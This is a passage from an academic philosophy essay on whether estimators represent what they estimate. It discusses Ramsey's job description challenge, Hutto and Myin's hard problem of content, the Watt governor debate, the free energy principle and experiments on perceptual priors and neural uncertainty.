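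A more serious problem is that a system can persist without doing anything to make itself persist. A bottle of water in a heated room stays within a narrow range of temperatures and exchanges heat with the air through its glass. The heater keeps it in that range, and nothing the bottle does helps explain why it stays there. Mann and Pain assume that a system's actions are part of what keeps it in its usual states. This is true of a bacterium, but it does not follow from having a blanket and a steady state. The conclusion therefore covers fewer systems than the free energy principle, and far fewer than the estimation claim.

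It also changes what makes something a representation. Mann and Pain point out that any two correlated things can model each other in the statistical sense. Rain leads more drivers to wear coats and causes more car crashes, so one could estimate where crashes happen from where drivers wear coats, but nobody would say that the coats represent the crashes. The bacterium's internal state differs from the coats because the bacterium acts on it and survives partly as a result. If that is why the state represents something, estimation alone is not enough for representation, and premise 4 is false as it stands.

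Amending premise 4 to say that an estimator with a suitable function represents what it estimates would still not make it quite right, because function and estimation can assign different values to the same state. In the invented system, the synchronisation map assigned an external state of 1.5 to an internal state of 3. Suppose the external state is the strength of a toxin, and an internal state of 3 makes a creature flee the right distance for a toxin of strength 2. The creature could easily evolve to do this if fleeing too far does less harm than not fleeing far enough. By Mann and Pain's rule, its internal state then represents a strength of 2. If the actual strength is 1.5, the synchronisation map gives the right estimate, but the creature still misrepresents the toxin.

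## Anti-representationalist objections

Some philosophers deny that a state represents anything, even if it covaries with something in the world and has a function. Others ask what we gain by saying that it does. They reject premise 4, that an estimator represents what it estimates, and a few also reject premise 1.

### What a representation has to do

William Ramsey opens *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) with an example from astronomy. When astronomers believed that the stars circled the Earth every day, they needed a solid sphere to explain how the stars kept their positions relative to each other. Copernicus explained the stars' apparent motion by the rotation of the Earth, which made the sphere unnecessary, but he kept it anyway. Ramsey thinks that many cognitive scientists have kept the word "representation" in much the same way, after adopting theories in which nothing functions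 as a representation.

Ramsey therefore sets a "job description challenge". As Ward (2026) explains, Ramsey separates the question of what makes a physical state function as a representation from the question of what gives it its content. A theory can answer the second question without answering the first, as Premise 4 does. It specifies that an estimator's content would concern the estimand, but doesn't explain why a state that fits the definition of an estimate functions as a representation.

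Ramsey's main target is the receptor notion, on which a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Tanned skin was one counterexample, and *Representation Re-construed*, a reply to Ramsey, lists others from his book. On the receptor notion, the firing pin of a gun would represent whether the trigger is depressed, and rusting iron would represent the presence of water and oxygen.

The firing pin is awkward for premise 4 because it is a good estimator. Someone who saw only the pin could tell, almost without error, whether anyone had pulled the trigger. The pin also has a function, and the cartridge responds to the pin. Yet we can explain the shot completely by saying that the trigger releases the pin, which strikes the cartridge.

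A tan is also useful, because its dark pigment absorbs light and so gives the skin some protection against further sunlight. But no part of the body uses the tan as information about recent sun exposure.

In a later chapter, *Tacit representation and its problems*, Ramsey concludes that cognitive scientists should abandon the receptor notion, but can keep the theories and describe the states as causal relays. Sprevak, reviewing the book, explains that Ramsey thinks this change of wording would have little effect on the practice of cognitive science. In *The receptor notion and its problems*, however, Ramsey says that classical theories, which treat thinking as computation over symbols, can meet the challenge.

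*Representation Re-construed* agrees that firing pins and rust represent nothing, but denies that cognitive scientists use the receptor notion as Ramsey describes it. It argues that they attribute representations only to systems they construe as organisms. This is probably a fairer account of what they do than Ramsey's, but it doesn't help premise 4, because the definition of an estimator doesn't depend on whether we regard the system as an organism.

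In *Representations gone mental*, Morgan (2013) questions Ramsey's contrast between receptors and maps. A receptor with many possible states also has a structure. The heights of a thermometer's column preserve the order of the temperatures, much as a map preserves the order of the towns along a road. If this is all that distinguishes a map, Ramsey can't accept maps as representations and reject receptors. But plants contain structures of this kind too, so Morgan doesn't conclude that receptors are mental representations, and thinks we need a richer notion of representation for abilities like memory and imagery.

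Ward suggests adding the condition that a state that directs action is a representation only if it can be separated from any particular behaviour. Someone who wants a cup of tea may fill the kettle, walk to a café, or wait until the kitchen is free, whereas the movement of a firing pin always has the same effect. An estimate could meet a similar condition if, for example, a person who believed that the room was at 23 degrees could open a window, take off a jumper or remember the temperature for later. But the definition of an estimator doesn't require this.

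### Covariation and truth

Ramsey asks what a representation does, whereas Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin ask where its content could come from. They call this the hard problem of content. Their argument in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) runs roughly as follows:

1. A state has content only if it presents the world as being a certain way, so that it could be true or false, or at least accurate or inaccurate.
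2. The only information that a naturalist can take for granted is covariation.
3. Covariation is neither true nor false, and neither accurate nor inaccurate.
4. So the information that a naturalist can take for granted does not amount to content.

The third step is hard to deny. Smoke covaries with fire, but smoke from a machine at a concert is not an error about fire. A correlation also holds over many occasions, while a mistake happens on one.

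Defenders of premise 4 can reply that an estimate does have an error on each occasion. But this error is only a difference between two numbers. If 40 people are waiting at a bus stop and the next bus has 35 free seats, the difference is five, but the number of people is not a mistaken estimate of the number of seats. As with the frog's cell, the difference counts as an error only once we know what the first number is about.

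A better reply, from teleosemantics, attacks the second step. If the function of the frog's cell firing is to get food into the frog, then firing at a pellet is a failure. Hutto and Myin agree that evolution has directed the frog's responses at certain things, but they say this directedness has no content. A heart that stops pumping has also failed to perform its function, but we wouldn't call it false.

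The heart fails because something has gone wrong with it, whereas the frog's cell and tongue are working normally when the frog swallows a pellet. That difference alone does not show that the cell's state can be incorrect, since a well-made key also fails if someone has changed the lock. But the key keeps the same shape whatever happens to the lock, while the cell fires on some occasions and not on others, and the frog acts accordingly. It seems reasonable to call a state like that correct or incorrect.

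Hutto and Myin would still object that content presents its object in one way rather than another, for example as a fly rather than as food, and that natural selection doesn't distinguish between the two. By this strict standard, perhaps only creatures with language have contentful thoughts. Hutto and Myin then have to explain how creatures without such thoughts developed language. They appeal to shared social practices, but explaining language this way isn't obviously easier than explaining the content of the frog's cell.

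Premise 4 is weak by either standard. An estimator need not have a function or take part in a social practice, so there may be nothing that makes a numerical difference count as a mistake.

### The steam engine

Van Gelder's argument about the Watt governor, in *What might cognition be, if not computation?* (1995), starts from the problem of keeping a steam engine's speed steady. When an eighteenth-century engine powered several looms, attaching another slowed the engine and disturbed the work on the others, so a person or a device had to let in more steam.

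A computer could do this in steps. It would measure the engine's speed and compare it with the desired speed. If they differed, it would measure the steam pressure, calculate the change in pressure and the valve adjustment required, make the adjustment, and start again. To make the comparison, a device like this needs an internal state that stands for the engine's speed.

Watt's device has no such steps, because the rising arms close the steam valve themselves. The following equation describes the arms:

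acceleration of θ = (nω)² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − r × (rate of change of θ)

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the vertical spindle, ω is the engine's speed, n is the gear ratio between engine and spindle, l is the length of the arms, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and r measures friction. The first term is the outward effect of the spinning, the second is gravity pulling the arms down, and the third damps their movement. A second equation, in the form that Baltieri and colleagues use, describes the engine:

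I × (rate of change of ω) = k cos θ − G

Here I is the flywheel's moment of inertia, G is the load, and k cos θ is the steam's driving force, which falls as the arms rise. Each equation contains a quantity that the other governs, so the arms and the engine continuously affect each other. Neither equation has a term for a measurement or a desired speed.

Van Gelder gives four reasons not to say that the arm angle represents the engine's speed, though he admits that it is tempting to say so. Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, answers each of them. For Bechtel, a representation involves three things: the thing represented, the state that represents it, and a user that acts on that state. In the governor, these are the flywheel's speed, the arm angle, and the valve.

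Van Gelder first observes that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replies that they don't need the word, because they already describe the angle of the governor's arms as standing in for the flywheel's speed. The speed cannot open or close a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put it into a form that could.

This is Bechtel's best argument, but it may count too many things as representations. A bicycle chain carries the motion of the pedals to a wheel that the pedals cannot turn directly, and nobody thinks the chain represents the pedals. Bechtel could answer that the chain supplies the force that turns the wheel, whereas the governor's arms only adjust a valve and the steam drives the engine. But a firing pin, like the arms, releases far more energy than it supplies, and nobody thinks it represents the trigger.

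Van Gelder argues that a correlation between arm angle and engine speed is not enough for representation. Bechtel agrees, which is why his account also includes a user. Van Gelder adds that the angle and speed are not properly correlated, because the arms lag behind the engine whenever its speed changes. Bechtel treats the lag as partial misrepresentation. This reply is consistent, but it assumes that the angle is about the speed, which is the point in dispute.

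Van Gelder's fourth reason, which he considers the deepest, is that angle and speed determine each other at every moment, and representation is too simple a relation to describe this. Bechtel sees no conflict, and an everyday example supports him. A driver who watches the speedometer and eases off the accelerator changes the speed and therefore the reading, but the speedometer still represents the speed.

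In *Representation in Dynamical Systems*, Hutson (2021) suggests that people resist Bechtel's reading because every part of the governor physically pushes another part. Hutson proposes that a part is a representation if we can separate the information it carries from the way the machine carries it. For example, an engineer could replace the governor's arms with a sensor and a wire, and the valve would open and close as before. But an engineer could also replace a firing pin with an electrical switch, so by this criterion the firing pin in Ramsey's counterexample is also a representation.

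*Feedback Control without Information Processing* takes the opposite view, using the example of the float that stops a toilet cistern from overflowing. When this regulator goes wrong, there is no information-processing part to repair, and one has to change something physical, such as the angle of the float's arm. The same is true of Watt's governor. Hutson is right that another device could do the governor's job by passing signals, but this doesn't show that Watt's governor works that way.

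### Speed or load?

Anyone who accepts Bechtel's reading also has to say what the arm angle represents, which is less obvious than it looks. Weinberger (2025) points out in *Homeostasis and Causal Control* that the governor matches the supply of steam to the load, and the speed at which the engine settles depends on the load. Most descriptions wrongly suggest that the governor holds the engine at a constant speed.

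The two equations imply this. When nothing is changing, the second gives cos θ = G/k, so the load alone fixes the angle. The first then gives the speed of the spindle, (nω)² = g/(l cos θ). For arms 30 centimetres long, the results are as follows:

| Load, as a share of the engine's maximum | Arm angle | Spindle speed (turns per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60° | 77 |
| 0.6 | 53° | 70 |
| 0.7 | 46° | 65 |

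Someone who saw only the arms could therefore work out either the speed or the load. Bechtel's view that the angle represents the speed fits Watt's reason for connecting the arms to the spindle. But the valve setting at 53 degrees is right only if the load is 0.6 of the maximum. If a signal represents whatever must be true for its user to succeed, as Millikan holds, the angle represents the load.

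The angle estimates both quantities, so premise 4 would imply that it represents both. The symmetry of covariation is another problem, because the engine's speed estimates the arm angle just as well as the angle estimates the speed. Bechtel can at least explain why representation runs in one direction, by pointing out that the valve uses the angle. So even if Bechtel is right about the governor, this supports the view that use makes a state a representation, but not the view that estimation does.

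Tonneau thinks that van Gelder and Bechtel disagree mainly because they use different conceptions of representation. This seems right, since they agree about how the governor works. Keijzer nonetheless warns against dismissing the dispute, and regards it as central to the shift from traditional cognitive science to dynamical and embodied approaches.

The governor is a poor guide to cognition as a whole because it is always connected to the engine it regulates, whereas a person can plan a picnic for next week. Bechtel mentions an argument by Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio that such tasks require representations of absent things.

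Describing a brain with the kind of equations van Gelder uses does not rule out representations either. Hutson reports a study of the rabbit's olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first receives signals about smells. The bulb's activity is chaotic until a smell arrives. Each smell the rabbit has learned then puts the bulb into a different repeating pattern, while an unfamiliar smell puts it into a separate chaotic state. Van Gelder and Robert Port themselves allow that such patterns can have "a representational status".

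### The governor as a predictor

The governor is the standard example of a device without representations, but Baltieri and colleagues have modelled it using active inference. Their model might seem to support representationalism. If the governor has a generative model and minimises prediction error, perhaps it is an estimator.

The details of the model don't support this. The arm angle is the observation, and the estimate is of a hidden state of the engine. That estimate stays at the target angle whatever the arms are doing. If the load is 0.6 of the maximum, for example, the target is 53 degrees. When the arms swing out to 60 degrees, the estimate remains 53, and the seven-degree difference drives the correction to the valve.

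As long as the load stays the same, the governor's supposed estimate is as constant as the painted thermometer's. It is a poor candidate for a representation, because it doesn't track the changes in speed to which the governor responds. Bechtel's candidate, the arm angle, appears in the model as data rather than as an estimate, so the model does not confirm Bechtel's reading.

The derivation also doesn't reproduce the equation of motion for the arms, which describes what the governor itself does.

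Baltieri and colleagues separate two claims that are often conflated in disputes about the governor: that it has representations, and that describing it in representational terms helps us understand it. They think the first is very hard to defend. Looking for the generative model inside the governor would be a "category mistake", because the model's noise terms express an observer's uncertainty and its parameters reflect an observer's choices. But they think the representational description can help scientists connect inference with control theory.

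Seth and colleagues regard the governor as being a model of its environment, from an observer's point of view, rather than having one. As a practical test, they suggest that the hypothesis that a system has a model can be justified if it leads to testable predictions that we would not otherwise have made. The hypothesis that a brain has a model could pass this test, but the governor fails it so far, because Baltieri and colleagues chose their constants to recover an equation that engineers already had.

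The derivation does little to settle the dispute between van Gelder and Bechtel, because Bechtel's argument is about how the valve uses the arms and doesn't require a generative model. If anything, the derivation counts against the estimation claim, because it shows how easily an estimator model can be fitted to a system.

### Organisms and the meaning of their surroundings

Enactivists object to the idea of estimation itself. They hold that organisms create meaning by keeping themselves alive, rather than recovering the hidden causes of their sensations. Sugar is food for a bacterium only because the bacterium can metabolise it. But an estimand is supposed to have a definite value whether or not anything estimates it, as the temperature of a room does. Enactivists conclude that food and danger are not estimands, because nothing is food or danger independently of an organism.

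This conclusion doesn't follow. Whether a shoe fits depends on the foot as well as the shoe, but a shop assistant can still estimate the fit and get it wrong. Similarly, what counts as food depends on the bacterium, but some bacteria swim towards chemicals that resemble a nutrient and that they cannot metabolise, and they still seem to have made a mistake.

Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer raise a more difficult problem in *Laying Down a Forking Path* (2022). The free energy principle, as they discuss it, assumes a steady state and a Markov blanket. But they argue that a living thing's history changes what it is sensitive to and how it behaves, so even the variables needed to describe it change. For instance, a child who learns to read begins to respond to differences between letters that previously did not affect what the child did.

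Free energy theorists have a partial answer, since the version of the principle that uses paths no longer requires a steady state. It still requires a list of variables. The list could cover every molecule, so that nothing new would ever have to be added, but it would not include food or letters. Someone would have to decide which combinations of molecules the internal states were about, and the covariation would not determine the choice.

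Kathryn Nave develops a related criticism in *A Drive to Survive* (2025). A machine remains the same machine when it is switched off, whereas an organism exists only as long as it keeps rebuilding itself from new material. Nave doubts that a framework based on the stability of systems can capture this. If Nave is right, premise 1 is least secure for living things, which had seemed the best candidates for having representations. This wouldn't show that organisms represent nothing, because an animal that constantly replaces its own material could still have a map of its territory.

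There may be some common ground between enactivism and the theorem of Virgo and colleagues. They point out that the models in their theorem arise from a system's dynamics, and suggest that in biology these models may be closer to the enactivist notion of meaning than to a traditional computational model.

### The Markov blanket trick

Vicente Raja, Anthony Chemero and three colleagues also attack the framework behind premise 1. In *The Markov blanket trick* (2021), they argue that the free energy principle extends Bayesian inference to everything by drawing a Markov blanket around it. Once the blanket is in place, we can call one side an inference about the other. Ramstead, who disagrees with them, summarises their main argument:

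1. If the free energy principle can describe a system, the system has a Markov blanket.
2. Some interesting systems have no Markov blanket.
3. So the principle cannot describe those systems.

Ramstead accepts that the argument is valid but rejects the second premise. The reply relies on a proof by Dalton Sakthivadivel about "soft" blankets, which are not completely sealed. An index of how far a system is from having a perfect blanket tends to zero as the system gets larger. Ramstead hopes that soft blankets will also cover things with changing boundaries, such as candle flames.

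This may well rescue the principle for very large systems, though a result about a limit does not show how close a particular cell or flame comes to that limit. But it makes premise 4 harder to believe, because representation would then be nearly everywhere, the kind of consequence Ramsey considers absurd.

Raja and colleagues also argue that some properties are neither internal nor external. Whether a person can climb a step, for example, depends on both the height of the step and the length of the person's legs. Ramstead answers that any relation a system tracks counts as external to it. This works if the system is a brain, because the step and the legs are both outside it, but less well if the system is the whole person, whose legs are not part of the surroundings.

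A further complaint is that active inference presupposes successful perception and action instead of explaining them. To make the governor model work, for example, Baltieri and colleagues had to specify that the governor's actions change the arm angle in the right direction. The model then describes a successful correction as a reduction in prediction error, but it doesn't explain why the correction goes in the right direction, which is due to the linkage between the arms and the valve.

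### What could change the critics' minds

Most of these critics don't dispute the facts behind the thin notion of representation. Ramsey accepts that receptors respond reliably to things, Hutto and Myin accept that states covary, and Baltieri and colleagues wrote down a generative model themselves. They deny that these facts make a state a representation for the system, or that calling it one helps to explain cognition.

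Ramsey (2015) goes slightly further and objects to using "representation" in a thin sense. *Must Cognition Be Representational?* argues against making representation part of the definition of cognition, because doing so encourages "wildly deflationary and explanatorily vacuous" notions of representation and undermines the empirical status of the theory that the mind works by representing things. The same worry applies to the estimation claim. If everything with a suitable boundary represents its surroundings, no experiment could show that a rat finds its way through a maze without representing it.

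Defenders can reply that it remains an empirical question which features of the maze the rat's brain estimates, and how accurately. That is true, but we can also ask which features the brain's activity covaries with, and how closely, and Ramsey would accept an answer in those terms.

A mathematical argument could reasonably change the minds of Raja and colleagues, or Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer, about premise 1, since part of their case concerns which systems satisfy the free energy principle's assumptions. An argument that only proves that more systems covary with their surroundings, or that they covary more closely, is unlikely to change anyone's mind about premise 4, because the critics already accept that the covariation exists.

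A different kind of theorem might do more to answer these objections. In Wentworth's example of the bets on rain, the person must keep track of the chance of rain after the weather chart is gone. The state that tracks this chance stands in for something absent and can guide many different actions, which is close to what Ramsey and Ward ask for. The theorem starts from what the person must be able to do, whereas the argument for the estimation claim starts from how an observer can describe a system.

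## Whether equations or experiments can settle the dispute

People who work with the same equations disagree about what represents what, and Karl Friston has co-written papers that reach at least three different conclusions. We might expect these researchers to agree if, as defenders of the estimation claim say, nobody had a mathematical justification for resisting it.

### One formalism and three verdicts

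In *A tale of two densities*, Ramstead and colleagues read the free energy principle as a form of enactivism. On their view, the generative model is a control system that selects actions to keep the organism in states in which it can live, and it serves survival more than truth. They add that a hand movement doesn't exist until the organism makes it, so the model that guides the movement can't be a copy of something already there.

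They don't abandon representation altogether. They accept that internal states resemble the surroundings in ways that the organism exploits, so the recognition model has something in common with a map. But the resemblance exists only because the organism creates and maintains it by acting, and the definition of an estimator includes no such condition. When Ramstead and Friston defended the estimation claim three years later, with Sakthivadivel, they were making a stronger claim, and what they added did not come from the equations.

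*Representation Wars* (Constant, Clark and Friston, 2021) argues for a compromise in which one model of the brain can contain both representational and non-representational processes. It counts a process as representational if the process is about something and has satisfaction conditions with respect to that thing.

Constant and colleagues' example of the second kind is someone who stops at a red light at four in the morning with nobody around. A driver could decide to brake by inferring a hidden state of the world, such as whether other cars have right of way, and then comparing the likely results of stopping and going. They think this process is representational. But years of driving may also have linked the red light directly to stopping, without any belief about other cars. They call this "deontic" action and hold that it isn't about anything.

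The formalism clearly has room for both routes. It can't tell us which one a driver uses, as a small invented model shows. Suppose that when the driver stops, the cross traffic has right of way 90% of the time, and when the driver goes, 10% of the time. The light is red 95% of the time if the cross traffic has right of way, and 5% of the time otherwise. Then

P(red | stop) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

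P(red | go) = 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14

If stopping and going were equally likely beforehand, a red light makes stopping 86% likely. If we delete the cross traffic from the model and keep only the numbers 0.86 and 0.14, the probability of stopping is the same, so the driver's ordinary behaviour fits both models. To tell them apart, we would have to intervene, for example by telling the driver that the side road is closed. This gives a driver who relies on a belief about cross traffic a reason to go, but a driver who relies on habit alone will still stop.

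The armistice also has trouble meeting its own second condition, which requires success with respect to the thing the process is about. Constant and colleagues say that perception gets it right when it is right with respect to one's own beliefs, because the brain's guess approximates a posterior that comes from the brain's own model. But a guess can match that model and still be wrong about the world, as with the neighbour's dog.

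Their verdict on the red light also conflicts with the estimation claim. The state that makes the driver stop covaries with the colour of the light, so it estimates the colour and, according to the claim, represents it. Followers of Millikan might agree that it represents something, but because the state can make the driver stop when there is no need to, as when the light is stuck on red. So three groups can accept the same diagram of the driver and disagree about whether it contains a representation.

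### What each side takes for granted

Pezzulo and Sims (2021), in *Modelling ourselves*, think that disagreements like this come from the assumptions people bring with them. They suggest that the debate about the free energy principle may reveal more about the participants than about the principle, and they find four notions of representation at work in it:

- An organisational notion asks whether an internal state is separate from what it stands for. Anything with a Markov blanket passes.
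- A structural notion asks whether internal states share the structure of their target, as a map does.
- A content-related notion asks what the model describes. A simulated rodent could model walls and corridors, or it could model only which sensations follow which movements of its whiskers. Some people would call only the first model a representation.
- A functional notion asks whether the system can use the state when its target is absent, as when someone sits at home and thinks about which route to take to work.

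The functional notion is a good test of their diagnosis because it gives clear answers. Two coupled pendulums can fall into step, and each then carries information about the other, but neither can consider which other pendulum to fall into step with. An agent that plans, as free energy theorists model it, works out what it would observe after each possible series of actions before it takes any of them. It uses its own model to generate observations that would normally come from the world. On the functional notion, the planner has representations and the pendulums don't, whereas on the organisational notion they all do, so the diagnosis is right so far.

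However, choosing a notion doesn't settle whether a mouse plans in this way. That is a factual question, and there is evidence about it. Place cells are brain cells that normally fire when an animal is at a particular spot. Baker and colleagues mention that researchers have interpreted some of their activity as an imagined path through a maze that the mouse has never taken. If that interpretation is correct, the mouse's coupling to its present surroundings can't explain what its brain is doing.

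There are also arguments for choosing one notion of representation over another. Hutto and Myin object that planning only reuses abilities for perceiving and acting, and that if those abilities don't involve representation, reusing them won't create any. Pezzulo and Sims answer that something can become a memory without having started as one, and that the model has a new function in planning. They admit that this reply works only if we care more about a state's function than its content.

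I think they concede slightly too much here. We can compare notions of representation by asking what each helps to explain. If an inner state stands for a path the mouse is not on, that would help explain why the mouse turns left at the fork. Once we know how the pendulums are coupled, we learn nothing more about their movement by adding that each represents the other. This is a reason to prefer the functional notion, and it doesn't depend on already assuming that notion.

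### Information, format and use

Experiments might show which route a driver uses or whether a mouse plans, even if equations can't. Baker and colleagues number their three standards, which makes it easier to see what an experiment supports. Level 1 is carrying information, Level 2 is being useful or usable, and Level 3 is actually being used.

Signals leaving the eye illustrate the difference between carrying information and having it in a usable format. They contain enough information to identify an object, but in such a tangled form that the brain needs several more stages of processing to extract it. Neuroscientists usually test for a usable format with a linear decoder, which takes a weighted sum of the activity of many cells and checks whether the sum predicts the feature of interest. A successful decoder shows that the rest of the brain could use the information, but not that it does.

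The estimation claim belongs at Level 1, provided its defenders exclude constant estimators like the painted thermometer. An estimator needs no task, and nothing has to respond to its estimates. Baker and colleagues don't regard Level 1 as inferior, since computer scientists find it useful, so defenders could say that estimators represent in this sense. They would be right, but hardly anyone in the dispute would disagree. It would be a mistake for them to then use the conclusion as though it belonged at Level 3.

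Slipping between levels seems easy. At a conference in 2024, Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster which level they used when thinking about representations and which they used when publishing. In this small, informal poll, some people thought at a higher level than they published, and nobody did the reverse.

### Retraining an assumption about light

Most people see a shaded disc that is bright at the top as a bump, and the same disc turned upside down as a dent. The shading fits either shape, but the visual system interprets it as if light came from above. Bayesian psychologists treat this assumption as a prior. A model with such a prior fits what people see, but so might many other models, so it is interesting to see what happens if someone changes the prior.

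Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004), in *Re-learning the light source prior*, used touch to change where observers assumed light came from. Observers first looked at discs with one eye and reported whether each was convex or concave, which revealed where they assumed the light was. During training they could also touch the discs, whose felt shapes were consistent with light coming from 30 degrees to one side of that position. When observers later judged the discs by sight alone, their assumed light position had moved slightly in the trained direction. The shift also affected how light or dark they judged the surfaces of a different object to be, a task they had not practised.

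Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010), in *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, give a simple model of such judgements:

odds that a disc is convex = probability of light from its bright side ÷ probability of light from the opposite side

If a disc's bright side is 80 degrees from the top, and the observer has a fairly broad prior for the light's direction that peaks directly overhead (a circular bell curve with a concentration of 2), the odds favour a bump by 2 to 1, so the observer should see one about 67% of the time. If training moves the peak 10 degrees away from the bright side, the odds become even. If it moves the peak 10 degrees towards the bright side, the observer should see a bump about 80% of the time. A single change to the prior therefore predicts a different change in how often the observer sees a bump for every orientation of the disc.

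The 2010 experiment tested each observer in blocks of 192 judgements, covering 24 orientations. Eleven people trained by touch for several hours, and the direction they assumed light came from shifted significantly on the first day. Those retested over the following week still showed the effect. Another eleven had the same training but also wore glasses that let them see the true depth of the discs throughout, and they learned much less despite having more information.

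The researchers suspected that the glasses had prevented people from making mistakes, whereas someone who trained by touch alone would see a dent, reach out, and feel a bump. To check this, they trained ten more people without touch and showed them the true depth only at intervals. These people learned about as well as those who had used touch. The visual system seems to revise its assumption mainly when it has got a shape wrong and then receives feedback that corrects it.

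This goes well beyond fitting an estimator to behaviour. These observers have something inside them that changes with experience and then changes how they see new images, whereas the bottle of water's "prior" was only a fact about the local weather. They can also discover errors, which was one of the features that made maps look like representations.

Still, people may have several local assumptions about light rather than a single stored belief. Champion and Adams (2007), in *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior*, found that training shifted the assumed light when people judged shapes, but not when they searched for an odd disc among others. The learning in the 2010 experiment also survived days of ordinary life, when the light was presumably mostly overhead. The researchers infer that people kept the new assumption for the laboratory and used the old one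 elsewhere.

Similar training doesn't always change a prior. In *Visual Effects of Haptic Feedback Are Large but Local*, a 2011 study of a related task, touch strongly affected the shapes people saw, but the effect soon faded, and the researchers thought it unlikely that any prior had changed. *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate* distinguishes whether the light prior can change from whether it is a basic representation specific to lighting. A general learning mechanism with no built-in knowledge about light might acquire the same assumption.

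### Reading uncertainty from the visual cortex

The light experiments measure a prior through what people report. Neuroscientists have also looked for uncertainty inside the brain. In one experiment, they recorded from many cells at once in the visual cortex of monkeys that were sorting images into categories by orientation. A monkey could do better at this task by taking account of how uncertain it was on each trial.

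Suppose, using invented numbers, that both categories are centred on vertical, but that images in the narrow category typically tilt by about 3 degrees and those in the wide category by about 15. If the monkey's view is sharp, with an error of about 2 degrees, it should choose the narrow category for any apparent tilt up to about 6 degrees. If its view is blurred, with an error of about 10 degrees, it should do so up to about 13. The monkey should therefore put an image that appears to tilt by 10 degrees in the wide category if its view is sharp and in the narrow one if its view is blurred. A monkey that kept only its best estimate of the tilt could not treat these two cases differently.

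On each trial, the researchers decoded a likelihood function for orientation from the cells' activity. A wide function means the activity is compatible with many orientations. The likelihood functions predicted the monkeys' decisions better than single estimates of orientation did. This remained true when the researchers compared only trials with the same true orientation, so the result wasn't just due to some orientations being harder to see. Fluctuations inside the brain seem to have affected what the monkeys chose.

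The simplest free energy mathematics doesn't predict that a system will track changes in its uncertainty. In the Gaussian systems for which theorists prove that internal states encode a posterior, the width of that posterior is the same whatever the blanket state. Such a system's guess can be better or worse, but its uncertainty never changes. Evidence that monkeys keep track of their uncertainty therefore supports a specific hypothesis about monkeys, not the idea that everything with a boundary does the same.

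Neuroscientists also disagree about how the brain encodes uncertainty. *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability* (Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the average strength of the cells' responses encodes a visual feature, while variation in how strongly the cells amplify their input encodes uncertainty about it. *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex* (Orbán, Berkes and colleagues, 2016) proposes that each pattern of activity is a sample from the inferred distribution, so more variable activity means more uncertainty. These are rival interpretation maps, but unlike the readings of the counting machine, they make different predictions about how the cells will behave.

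### From Bayesian models to Bayesian brains

Philosophers disagree about how much to conclude from the predictive success of Bayesian models. Realists think brains contain something like priors and likelihoods and combine them roughly as Bayes' theorem requires. A common argument for realism is that Bayesian models predict perception so well that it would be a miracle if they were false. On its own this argument is weak, because Kepler's equation can be used to predict the position of Mars accurately even though Mars does not solve the equation.

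A better argument draws on the philosopher Michael Rescorla, whose *Bayesian Models of the Mind* describes models on which certain mental processes conform, at least approximately, to Bayesian norms. According to his *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation* (2018), psychology explains people's actions and experiences by specifying how they would have differed if an intervention had altered those people's psychological states. On this view, the explanation in the light experiments is that people would have seen a dent instead of a bump if their prior had been different. Adams and colleagues changed something that behaves like a prior, and people's judgements changed accordingly. Nobody could do the same with Mars, because no part of the planet contains a guess that we could alter.

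I find this a fairly persuasive argument that some perception involves real estimation. It supports premise 3 in particular cases, in the demanding sense of "estimator", and it relies on evidence we don't have for most systems with a Markov blanket.

*Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind* (Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann, 2018) argues that realism about Bayesian models is unwarranted, because they are not simpler, more unifying or more rational than other approaches to how minds deal with uncertainty. If a rival model predicts the same judgements, the Bayesian model's success gives us no special reason to believe its parts are real.

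This is a good reply to the argument from miracles. It is less effective against the argument from interventions, since a rival explanation would also have to predict what happens when the assumed direction of light changes, including the effect on a task that people had not practised. It might well do so, for instance by proposing that the brain stores a habit of seeing certain patterns of shading in certain ways, with no probabilities involved, and that training alters the habit. But the rival explanation would then need something that functions much like an assumption about light, and the dispute would be about whether it has the form of a probability distribution.

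Ned Block argued in 2018 that even a good Bayesian account of perception doesn't need probabilistic representations. Cells that respond most strongly to vertical motion also respond somewhat to horizontal motion, but vertical motion seen in good conditions doesn't look at all horizontal. The monkey experiment counts against Block if the question is what guides choices. It doesn't show how the images looked to the monkeys, and Block distinguishes perception from the decisions we base on it.

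### What interventions add to decoding

The monkey experiment doesn't show that the brain uses the likelihood functions, a weakness that the light experiments mostly avoid. The researchers decoded these functions themselves, and the functions could predict a monkey's choices even if its brain didn't use them. For example, if a monkey's attention wandered, the activity in its visual cortex might become noisier and its choices might change, without the noise causing the change. Baker and colleagues cite evidence that the brain doesn't use all the information that scientists can decode from it.

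Changing neural activity directly is a much better test. Area MT of the visual cortex responds to the direction of motion, and interfering with it changes monkeys' judgements of which way a field of dots is moving. Electrically stimulating the face area makes people see something like a face, and damage to it impairs face recognition but leaves other visual abilities intact.

To show that part of a brain represents something, an intervention on it must have the specific effect that the supposed content predicts. A stroke might well stop a frog from catching flies, but we would not conclude that the damaged tissue represented flies. In the invented sorting task, stimulation that shifted the decoded tilt by 5 degrees should change the monkey's choices as much as tilting the image by 5 degrees. Stimulation that widened the likelihood function without moving its peak should push the boundary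 from 6 degrees towards 13. If the monkey instead became generally worse at the task, we would have shown that vision needs the stimulated part, but not that the part represents uncertainty.

Experiments can also narrow down content without touching the brain. Baker and colleagues describe studies in which frogs hunted cardboard cut-outs with the shape and movement of worms just as they hunted real worms. Provided the frogs were using their normal mechanisms, this suggests they detect prey by features the cut-outs share with worms. The result doesn't settle whether the relevant state means "food" or "small moving thing".

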